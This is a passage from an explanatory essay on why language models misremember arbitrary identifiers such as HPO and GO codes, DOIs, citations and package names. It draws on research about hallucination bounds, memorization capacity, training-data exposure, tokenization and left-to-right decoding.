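For those people, the algorithm picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times in 365. If it were choosing between two options, it would be wrong half the time, and if it were choosing among existing HPO codes, it would be wrong 18,987 times in 18,988. The lower bound also rises with the number of options. The term 2/min|E_c| subtracts half a percentage point from the bound for birthdays and 0.01 points for HPO codes, but with a single wrong alternative it equals 2, which makes the bound useless.

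So once a question has a few hundred possible wrong answers, adding millions more barely changes the error rate. If models get DOIs wrong more often than birthdays, the extra bits in a DOI are a poor explanation, at least for pure guesses. Differences in the singleton rate could matter much more.

### What the theory assumes

The argument depends mostly on calibration, which there is good reason to expect after pretraining. If δ were not zero, the model could predict its training text better by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by one common factor. Training favors changes that improve prediction, so it should leave δ small. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 support this, finding the model well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But those tests used multiple-choice questions with four options. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over whole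 facts, regardless of wording, and concede that this may be intractable to measure.

A model can get below the error bound by abstaining. One that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very poorly. Adding abstentions to the training data is not enough, because a calibrated model learns how often people abstain on a question, not how often the model should. In the algorithm behind the upper bound, the model abstains on each question at the same rate whether or not the training data contain the answer. People who write an HPO code have usually looked it up, so the text around codes rarely contains an "I don't know" for the model to imitate.

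The theorem therefore applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. A language model could learn to behave similarly after pretraining, though its δ would be large. For this reason, OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guesses that remain after post-training largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

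Other simplifying assumptions are that the training data contain no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that users ask about the same things as the training text, in the same proportions. Relaxing these would probably raise the error rate. But Kalai and Vempala allow that real documents contain many related facts, which might make hallucination less common than their model implies. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns in 2025 largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

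References to publications fit the theory less well. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers repeat them, so few references should be singletons. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. The theory gives only a lower bound on the error rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it, but the singleton rate cannot be the main cause of these errors. That rate may explain more about DOIs than about titles, since many reference lists omit the DOI, but neither paper measures it for DOIs or HPO codes.

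Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault, since a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. They have a bound for this too. For questions with exactly one right answer among C options and no abstention:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

Here opt(G) is the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of a given type G can reach. Their example is a trigram model, an old kind that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", using either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart. That makes opt(G) 1/2, and with C = 2 the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen. Modern models don't have that limitation, but Kalai and Vempala raise another that might affect references: a model may be too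 small to store them all.

### Whether storage space is the limit

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information language models can store by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits of information. The researchers used the probabilities that a trained model gave to the correct values to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

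When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) stored at most about 2 bits of information per parameter. The result was the same when the facts were random ID strings instead of cities and employers, so arbitrary identifiers took up no more space per bit than other facts.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string carried 704 bits. Because the strings had no pattern to learn, the models could only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. As the researchers added more strings, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at that figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026)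 treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

Both methods count partial knowledge, so a model that has narrowed a code to 100 candidates gets credit for 16.6 bits. The capacities are therefore upper limits on the number of codes a model could reproduce exactly.

By these measurements, a model with 8 billion parameters can store between 16 and 29 billion bits. The table compares this capacity with two sets of identifiers. The number of registered DOIs grows daily, so the calculation uses a round 400 million, which gives 28.6 bits per DOI.

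| What the model stores | Bits | Share of capacity at 2 bits per parameter | Share at 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HPO codes, if it knows which exist | 0.27 million | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| All HPO codes, as free seven-digit numbers | 0.44 million | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 400 million DOIs | 11.4 billion | 71% | 40% |

The HPO list would fit into about 55 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, so lack of space cannot be why a model of this size gets the code for ataxia wrong. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 could reproduce nearly all the codes after extra training, which supports this.

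By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model has no room for all the DOIs plus the titles and authors it needs to tell 400 million papers apart, because it also has to store grammar, code and everything else it learns. The predictable parts of DOIs would reduce the total in the table, but the table leaves out the titles and authors, which would probably take up more space than the DOIs. A trillion-parameter model could hold the DOIs in less than 1% of its capacity, so lack of space alone is a weaker explanation for the largest models.

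These capacities were reached under favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. At that rate, our model would hold 8 billion bits, too few for the DOIs. Compressing a trained model so that each parameter takes up 4 bits, as people often do to run it on a small computer, cut the peak capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

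Irrelevant text reduced capacity the most. When seven of every eight training tokens were "junk" and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same 20-fold loss would have 0.4 billion bits left for useful facts. That is about 1,000 times what the HPO list needs, but less than 4% of what the DOIs need. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in these experiments had at most half a billion parameters.

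Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store real-world knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters, even with 100 passes over the data. The figures cover different collections and are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to say in general whether a model has enough room for "all facts".

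A model also has far more text to learn from than it can memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. In their experiments with real text, models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then memorized less about each passage and learned more patterns that apply to many. The format of an HPO code is such a pattern, because it helps predict all 18,988 codes. The digits 0001251 help only with ataxia, so a model can easily learn the format but not the digits, even though it has ample room for both.

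## How often the model saw the identifier, and whether its form helps

A model sees far more text about ataxia than text that gives its HPO code, HP:0001251, because most people who write about ataxia have no reason to include the code. The model can learn about the symptom from any textbook chapter or case report that mentions it, but it can learn which code belongs to the symptom only from text that contains both.

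Hier and colleagues measured this difference in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The average HPO term appears there 30,903 times and the average HPO code 1.1 times. Both distributions are very uneven, so most codes probably don't appear in the archive at all.

### Which codes models get right

The researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for the codes of all 18,988 HPO terms and of 4,023 terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a catalogue that biologists use to describe proteins. These GO terms name parts of the cell, and their codes are as arbitrary as the HPO's. The code for the nucleus, for instance, is GO:0005634. The prompt told the models to return only a code, so it did not allow "I don't know" as an answer.

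| | HPO | GO (parts of the cell) |
|---|---|---|
| Average appearances of a term in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average appearances of a code in PubMed Central | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Average uses of a term in annotation | 14.1 | 209.4 |
| Terms never used in annotation | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| Correct codes from GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Correct codes from Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |

GO terms are about eight times rarer than HPO terms in the archive, but their codes are nine times more common. Both models got GO codes right about twice as often as HPO codes. If familiarity with a symptom or cell part were enough to recall its code, the models should have done better on HPO codes.

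"Annotation" here means that experts have used a term to describe a disease (HPO) or a protein (GO) in a public database. The models gave the correct code for only 0.3% of the HPO terms and 0.4% of the GO terms that had never been used this way. By subtraction, they were right for only about 15% of the HPO terms even when experts had used them.

Hier and colleagues tested nine possible predictors of a correct answer. Four measure familiarity: how often the term appears in PubMed Central, how often the code appears there, whether experts have used the term in annotation, and how many times they have done so. The other five are the length of the term, its depth in the hierarchy, whether it has narrower terms, how varied the characters of the code are, and whether the code starts with 000. In a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from all nine, annotation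 and, for GO, appearances of the code had the most weight. The 000 prefix, though not a measure of familiarity, was also a strong predictor for HPO codes. The term's length, its depth and whether it had narrower terms mattered little.

For GPT-4o on the HPO, the regression correctly predicted success or failure for 95% of the terms, but predicting failure every time would have been right for 91%. The regression identified only 48% of the terms that GPT-4o got right. It was better at ranking terms. When given one term that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, it assigned the first a higher probability of success 95% of the time.

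These are correlations, and PubMed Central is only a stand-in for the training data. The whole HPO is free to download, so the models may well have seen at least one complete list of terms and codes. If they did, a few copies were not enough for them to recall the codes reliably.

The accuracy of a model's references to papers also depends on exposure. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. For the other 81, Niimi scored how similar in meaning the model's record was to the real one. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75) and was close to the maximum above about 1,000 citations. Niimi concludes that the model has memorized the records of such papers almost word for word.

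However, a wrong page number barely changes that kind of score. Niimi also gave each record two points if every field was right, one if some were wrong and none if the paper did not exist. Records for papers above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 points, so at least a third of those records contained an error. The averages imply that about 17 of the 100 records were flawless. In the partly wrong ones, the title, year and first author tended to be right, while the other details were merely plausible. For a 2022 paper called "Mega", GPT-4.1 gave the right title and first author but the wrong co-authors.

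### Identifiers that resemble the name

Models do much better on gene symbols, which are lexicalized. In tests by Pericharla and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 95.3% of proteins, but the right code for only 35.6% of GO terms and 8.8% of HPO terms. (The GO figure is higher than in the earlier study because this test covered only 1,839 terms, about as many as experts have used in annotation.) Even Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got 73.7% of the gene symbols right but only 0.4% of the HPO codes.

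Gene symbols are also far more common than the codes, so this comparison does not show that their form makes the difference. In a sample of 200 identifiers of each kind, gene symbols appeared in PubMed Central about 1,860 times each on average, GO codes 17 times and HPO codes 1.1 times.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, gives a better test of whether an identifier's form helps. Pericharla and colleagues used those 200 pairs from each terminology, spread evenly from the most common identifiers to the rarest, and wrote each pair as five differently worded questions. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each terminology and direction, with 20 passes through the questions, so each copy saw each of its pairs 100 times. They then tested the copies on the 200 training pairs and on thousands of pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data.

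| Task | Training pairs: newly right | Other pairs: newly right | Other pairs: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GO term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Protein to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| HPO code to term | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GO code to term | 33.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gene symbol to protein | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

The model memorized most of the GO codes it was trained on but did no better on other GO codes, as one would expect if nothing about a term determines its digits. For genes, however, training on 200 pairs also improved performance on other pairs. The net gain was 7.9 percentage points from symbol to protein and 2.4 points from protein to symbol. This is smaller than the 13.9% that the researchers highlight because the model also got some pairs wrong that it had previously gotten right.

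Llama had probably seen many of those other gene pairs in pretraining. It may have learned to build symbols from protein names, or it may have become better at retrieving symbols it already knew. Pericharla and colleagues favour the second explanation, though their experiment does not distinguish between the two. They suggest that the resemblance between symbol and name makes retrieval possible.

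The difference between the HPO and GO is harder to explain by form, because both use arbitrary seven-digit codes. With the same amount of training, the model learned 77% of the GO codes and almost none of the HPO codes. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, where more exposure to GO codes could have left weak traces that fine-tuning then strengthened. Wang and colleagues got Llama 2 to reproduce nearly all the HPO codes, so models can learn them, but doing so seems to take more repetition.

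To check whether the model represents gene symbols as similar to protein names, the researchers compared their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for a text inside the network. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A protein name had an average similarity of 0.54 to its own symbol and 0.48 to the symbols of other proteins. This difference is statistically clear but small compared with the variation between pairs (a standard deviation of about 0.1), so similarity alone would often pick the wrong symbol. For HPO and GO terms, the right code was no closer than the wrong ones.

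All three kinds of identifier were harder in reverse, when the model was given the identifier and asked what it meant. GPT-4o named the protein for 59.7% of gene symbols, the cell part for 18.4% of GO codes and the symptom for 0.2% of HPO codes. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that this is because authors usually write the name before the code. A model trained to predict the next token would then get practice at continuing "ataxia" with HP:0001251, but little at continuing the code with "ataxia". Models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which other researchers call the *reversal curse*. Scoring may also explain part of the difference, because a code has one correct form, but a symptom can be described in several ways, and an answer such as "poor coordination" would have counted as wrong for ataxia.

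### Names that are easy to make up

Identifiers made of words also make it easy for a model to produce convincing mistakes, as with the names of software packages. Programmers download packages from public registries by exact name, and most of these names consist of ordinary words and abbreviations.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. That is far below the error rate for HPO codes, but the models could choose which packages to mention, and popular ones probably make up most of the total. In a 2024 test with the same prompts, open-weight models invented 21.7% of the packages they mentioned, compared with 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, which is also open-weight.

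The invented names often combine familiar parts. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that people run on their own computers, lists "pyyamlplus" and "sklearn-ai", neither of which existed in the Python registry. A model can also get a name almost right. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of "genericarray" for the real Rust package "generic-array". It also reports that 39% of the most frequent invented names came from elsewhere, such as other programming languages or Windows.

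Different models tend to make some of the same mistakes. The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 distinct package names, including 104 that all five invented. He suggests that this happens because tutorials often use an informal name for a package, or because models extend a naming convention too far. These shared errors are a security risk because an attacker can register an invented name and put malware in the package. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered, at least one of them with malware.

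Some wrong names belong to real packages. Python programmers install a package called scikit-image but write "skimage" in their code. *Names Can Hurt* found a separate package registered as "skimage", so a model that tells someone to install "skimage" makes the same kind of mistake as one that gives ataxia the code for seizure. Errors are also hard to count when a package's install name differs from its name in code. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions because the models had used them correctly in code.

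How close an invented name is to a real one is also difficult to measure. Zheng and colleagues report that, excluding confusions with Rust's built-in modules, 86% of the invented names were within five edits of a real package, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character. But five edits can turn one short word into almost any other. Churilov used two registries with about five million names, and found that even a two-edit limit was too loose to be informative, since 81 of the 104 shared inventions were that close to a registered name. He therefore counts only the 54 that are a single edit away.

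Another problem is that the Rust figures may include parsing errors. Five of the ten most frequent inventions are standard Rust types with an extra "t" in front, such as "trefcell" for RefCell. The "t" looks more like a tab character that the researchers' software misread than part of a name a model made up.

When an identifier has a predictable part and an arbitrary part, models make their mistakes in the arbitrary part. Packages for the programming language Go are usually named by web address, and many are on GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that small coding models correctly began many addresses with "github.com", but more than half of those addresses were invented.

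A well-formed name also gives a model little sign that the package does not exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open-weight models to write code using made-up packages. The models accepted invented JavaScript package names 94% of the time, but misspellings of real package names only 14% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip for the nonexistent "dotenv-vault-lite".

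Larger models were much better at recognizing mathematically impossible tasks, but even those with at least 80 billion parameters accepted 85% of the made-up JavaScript and Rust packages. A model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, but it needs a nearly complete memory of the registry to know that a plausible name is unregistered. The prompts supplied the false names, so these rates do not measure how often models invent packages on their own.

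### How a model learns the pattern before the fact

Models may write plausible identifiers partly because they learn what an identifier usually looks like before they learn which one belongs to what. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small transformers, most with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, much like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. They then tested the models on new sentences about each person, so the models could not succeed just by repeating memorized ones.

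They compared each model with an ideal guesser that knows how common every birthplace, employer or other value is but nothing about any individual. The guesser's average loss is the entropy of the values:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of people who have the value v. If all existing HPO codes were equally likely, H would be 14.2 bits.

The models learned in three phases:

1. They quickly learned how common each value was, until they did as well as the ideal guesser.
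2. Their performance stopped improving, although training continued. This plateau lasted longer the more people there were in the data, almost in proportion.
3. They began to learn which values belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the models were learning which earlier words to attend to. To predict someone's birthplace, a model must use attention to bring information from the person's name to the position where it writes the birthplace. Until it does, its errors in predicting the birthplace do little to correct what it has stored about the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models but replaced their attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new models skipped the plateau.

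The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could learn the general method of recall from a few frequent examples. After that, however, the rarest people slowed its learning. A large chatbot has presumably long since learned how to recall facts in general, so the main obstacle to recalling ataxia's code is how rarely the code appears.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. As soon as the models began learning facts about individuals, they became overconfident about these people too, although less so than about people in the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on new people, it quickly lost much of its earlier knowledge and learned the new facts only later. A milder form of this loss may explain why fine-tuning made Llama forget some gene symbols.

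The biographies are much simpler than real text, but the three phases also appeared with other model sizes and with a network without attention.

### Random strings and the need for repetition

Models can still learn arbitrary strings. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored random IDs, but only after many exposures. Researchers measure how much repetition a model needs by planting sequences in the training text and later checking whether the model can reproduce them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2019, and their planted sequences included random numbers. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the best-supported finding since then is that repetition makes models memorize more, and larger models need fewer repetitions.

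Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted 256-token passages into the training data while continuing to train Pythia, a family of open models. They also inserted versions with the tokens shuffled, which are closer to arbitrary identifiers. After a single exposure, the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row from an ordinary passage and about five from a shuffled one.

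Five tokens would be enough for an HPO code, but this test was much easier than a question about ataxia. The researchers prompted the model with up to 64 tokens from the passage itself, tried many starting points and counted the longest match. They also tested the model within 200 training steps of the exposure, before it had much time to forget.

With 20 to 40 exposures, the models still memorized less of the shuffled passages than of the ordinary ones in all but one of the six versions tested. Ordinary text is easier because a model can predict some of the words from grammar and meaning instead of memorizing them all.

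The same ability can make a model seem to have memorized something it saw only once. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce. Some were more common than a simple search had suggested. Others followed a template or a numerical order, and the model could complete them before it had seen them. An ordered list of episode numbers could create this impression, but a list of HPO terms and their codes could not.

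Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested identifiers more directly by planting biographies of invented people in the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each biography gave details such as a birthplace, an email address and a random ID, and appeared between 0 and 256 times. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion training tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model was almost always right in the easiest tests, which supplied the rest of the biography and in some cases a list of possible answers. Results for IDs, emails and occupations stood out from those for other details, so a model can learn one fact from a document and miss another.

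The same number of copies had less effect when the researchers trained on 500 billion tokens, so memorization depends on how common a text is relative to the rest of the training data. If only relative frequency mattered, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 2,400 copies to match the effect of 16 copies among 100 billion. The real number is probably lower for the largest models, because they memorize more easily. Timing matters too, since by the end of training the 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten the biographies when they appeared only in the first quarter.

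Accuracy also dropped sharply when the prompt contained only the person's name. A question about ataxia's code is similar, since it gives the name of the symptom but none of the text that surrounded the code in training. When biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model answered more name-only questions correctly if it had seen paraphrases instead of exact copies. A code that appears in many differently worded sentences may therefore be easier to recall than one that appears equally often in copies of the same list.

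## How a code is split into tokens and written piece by piece

However often the training text shows ataxia's code, the model never sees HP:0001251 as a single unit, only as a series of tokens.

### Three ways to cut a number

Developers have used three methods to split numbers into tokens. The oldest treats digits like any other text. As *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains, a program starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and makes that pair a token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Which numbers get their own token is haphazard, so 710 may have one while 711 does not.

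Newer tokenizers usually split numbers by a fixed rule. Some give every digit its own token. Others have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into groups of three from the left. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits and OpenAI's latest open models use groups of up to three.

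| Method | Pieces of 0001251 | Tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 1 | 7 | Llama 2, Qwen, Gemma 2 |
| Groups of up to three from the left | 000, 125, 1 | 3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 |
| Learned merges | depends on the vocabulary, perhaps 000, 12, 51 | varies | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |

The same number can also be split differently in different contexts. With groups of three, the year 2025 on its own becomes 202 and 5. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of the compact date 20250312, which becomes 202, 503 and 12, so the last digit of the year shares a token with the month. If the day comes first, as in 12032025, the pieces are 120, 320 and 25.

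HPO codes mostly avoid this problem because they always have seven digits, but spreadsheets often drop the leading zeros. This makes little difference for ataxia, because 1251 becomes 125 and 1, the same pieces that follow 000 in the full code. But the digits of HP:0012824, the code for "Severity", normally become 001, 282 and 4, and without the leading zeros they become 128 and 24. A model trained on both versions has to learn two unrelated sequences for one code.

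### What the cuts do to arithmetic

Most of the evidence that these cuts matter comes from arithmetic. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, with and without commas. The commas make the tokenizer group digits from the right, so 8302080 becomes 8, 302 and 080 instead of 830, 208 and 0, and thousands line up with thousands. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, but separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help. This shows that the gain came from the grouping rather than the familiar look of commas.

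In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed how digits were grouped into tokens without adding separators. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

These results don't apply to codes, because recalling the code for ataxia doesn't involve lining up columns of digits. How a model splits the numbers it writes could still matter, and Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated this from how it splits the numbers it reads. They trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some models read each number digit by digit and others read it as a single token, and the researchers varied the form of the answer independently. They also reversed the order of the digits in every number, so that a model could start with the units and carry as it went.

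Models learned addition quickly and reliably when they wrote the answer one digit at a time, whichever way they read the question, but often failed to learn it when they had to write the whole answer as one token. Even so, the best models that read single digits and wrote whole numbers reached a final accuracy of 98.9%. Only models that both read and wrote whole numbers lagged behind, with a best final accuracy of 85.3%.

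The researchers then used probes to test which digits of the answer the network had worked out just before it began to write. In models that write the whole number at once, the probes could detect all three digits. In models that write one digit at a time, they could detect the first but did little better than chance on the other two. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes the same difference in principle between Llama 3, which must produce the full answer at once, and Gemma 2, which can work out the later digits after writing the first.

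If recall works the same way, a model that writes single digits might start writing the code for ataxia before its network has retrieved the end of the code. But Baeumel and colleagues did not test recall, and their result depends on the task. When they put the digits back in the normal order, the first digit of a sum could depend on a carry from the second, and the probes' accuracy at reading the second digit in advance rose from 11% to 29% in one type of model and from 12% to 69% in another.

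Comparisons between models often ignore how each model splits numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 described how the models did this. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently, without mentioning the difference.

### What the cuts do to recall

There is much less evidence about recall. Studies of dates provide only partial evidence because they mix recall with calculation. Bhatia and colleagues scored how badly each tokenizer breaks up a date and compared the scores with accuracy for six models and four historical periods. The correlation was −0.61, so models tended to do worse on dates that were badly broken up. But those dates were often historical or future dates, which are rarer in training text, and the models differed in size. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*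 (2026) found that broken-up dates were a major obstacle in languages with little training text, but only weakly related to accuracy in English, German and Chinese. The paper suggests that models learn to put the fragments together if they see them often enough.

Names show a similar pattern. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models represent a name in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, as similar to the same name in Latin letters. Longer token sequences made a match less likely, but length alone did not decide the outcome, since 36 of the 159 names with 11 or 12 tokens still matched. Converting names automatically to Latin letters reduced the number of tokens but did not reliably improve the results. Using the spelling that people actually use did improve them, so familiarity seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

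Zheng and colleagues also tested models on factual questions, cutting the words into random smaller pieces that the models had never seen in that arrangement. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell by only one percentage point, from 70%, while Llama 3.1 8B lost about 10 points and OLMo 2 7B about 22. A strong model can therefore recognize a subject from unusual pieces. However, the models wrote their answers in ordinary tokens, so the experiment does not show whether how text is split matters when a model has to write out a code.

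In one series of experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li gave invented people random IDs, varying the length of each part of an ID from 1 to 50 tokens and the number of different tokens from 20 to 40,000. The models' peak capacity stayed at about 2 bits per parameter, so spreading the same information over more tokens did not use more storage.

That result comes from models that saw each ID 1,000 times. When each fact appeared only 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li found that tokenization had a small effect in their smallest models, which stored more when the tokenizer could keep a year such as 1991 whole than when it split the year into four digits. They call this a minor issue, but it leaves open whether splitting matters more for codes as rare in training text as most HPO codes.

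A different field offers a test with actual document numbers. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, trained language models to answer a question with the number of the document that contains the answer, using only their weights. They compared three kinds of number:

- an arbitrary number written as a string of digits, like an HPO code
- an arbitrary number with a single token of its own
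- a number whose digits describe the document's content

To make the meaningful numbers, software sorted the documents into ten groups by meaning, gave each group a digit, and divided large groups again in the same way. Documents on similar subjects then had numbers that began alike. Both the single tokens and the meaningful numbers worked better than plain digit strings, so splitting an arbitrary number into digits does seem to hurt performance somewhat. However, a separate token for every document also gives the network extra parameters to store it in, which may explain some of the single tokens' advantage.

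Even the single-token version required training on every document. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Computed, not Memorized*, point out that a model can only memorize what the tokens in existing numeric document codes mean. They built codes whose parts the model can work out from a document's content, which substantially improved results for documents it had not seen in training. Applying this method to ataxia would require changing its code.

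### How errors add up from left to right

When a code is split into several tokens, the model can make a mistake at each one. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n tokens right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per token | Three tokens all right | Seven tokens all right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 48% |
| 80% | 51% | 21% |

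The three large tokens in the table are not inherently safer than the seven small ones. A three-digit token has 1,000 possible values and a single digit has ten, so each large token is harder to get right. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, it gets a group of three right 73% of the time and the whole seven-digit code right 48% of the time, however the tokenizer splits it. A pure guess at three digits has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, whether they form one token or three.

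Assuming that errors are independent is also a simplification. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of codes perfectly and writes nonsense for the rest. It gets at least 90% of the digits right, like the model in the table, but it gets 90% of the codes right instead of 48%. This may be closer to the truth for arbitrary codes, because a model that has learned a code well can usually reproduce all of it.

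The addition experiments by Baeumel and colleagues show both patterns. Models that read and wrote whole numbers got the hundreds digit right 96.4% of the time, the tens digit 92.2% and the units digit 85.7%. If the errors were independent, 76% of the answers would be entirely right. In fact, 85.3% were, so the errors mostly fell in the same answers. In models that read whole numbers but wrote one digit at a time, the errors hardly overlapped, and 98.6% of the answers were entirely right, close to the 98.5% expected if the errors were independent.

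Errors can also concentrate at one position. GPT-3.5 solved only about 8% of addition problems written without commas when the sum had more digits than either number being added. Singh and Strouse found that in nearly all the failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. An average accuracy per token would hide this pattern.

The order of writing matters because the model never goes back to change a token. Suppose it gives 000 a probability of 0.4 as the first piece of ataxia's code and is then certain of 125 and 1. It gives 001 a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over six other codes. The correct code is the most probable, at 0.4 compared with 0.1 for each of the others. But greedy decoding picks 001 first, and no continuation can then produce HP:0001251. The model instead completes a plausible code that begins with 001, which may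 belong to a real symptom.

Tay and colleagues avoided some of these mistakes with *beam search*, which keeps several unfinished codes and compares their total probabilities. Chatbots generally commit to one token at a time, though they can correct an answer afterwards or draft it first. Drafting helps with arithmetic. GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all its lost accuracy when Singh and Strouse had it repeat each problem with commas before answering. But drafting a code is useful only if the model can detect that the code is wrong.

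### Why codes that start with 000 do better

In the regression by Hier and colleagues, the 000 prefix strongly predicted a correct HPO code. They suggest that this may be an effect of tokenization, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both split codes into predictable chunks. Another possible explanation is that a model that has written 000 has only four digits left to recall.

Tokenization alone is a weak explanation. When digits are split into groups of three, every HPO code has three tokens, and 000 and 001 are each a single token. 000 stands out only because it is common.

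If all existing codes are equally likely, a code that starts with 000 takes as much information to specify as any other HPO code, 14.2 bits. Fewer digits remain after the prefix, but the model must also get the prefix right. The prefix carries −log₂(0.34) = 1.56 bits, and choosing among the roughly 6,500 codes that share it takes another 12.66. The prefix helps only if the model tends to write 000 when its prediction is uncertain. It then gets the first token right by default for a third of the codes, but gets all the other codes wrong.

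The Gene Ontology (GO) tests both explanations, because its codes also have seven digits and both models split them the same way. If either explanation were enough, the 000 prefix should help there too, but Hier and colleagues found a negligible effect. A habit of writing 000 might be weaker for GO codes, since only 16% of them start that way, compared with 34% in the HPO.

Exposure may explain the difference better. If curators numbered HPO entries roughly in the order they added them, the low numbers belong to the oldest entries, which have had the most time to appear in databases and on web pages. The regression includes how often each code appears in PubMed Central, but HPO codes are so rare there that this count may miss most of the exposure. The prefix's effect could then partly reflect the entry's age. GO codes are more common, so the count probably captures more of their exposure,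 leaving less to be explained by the prefix.

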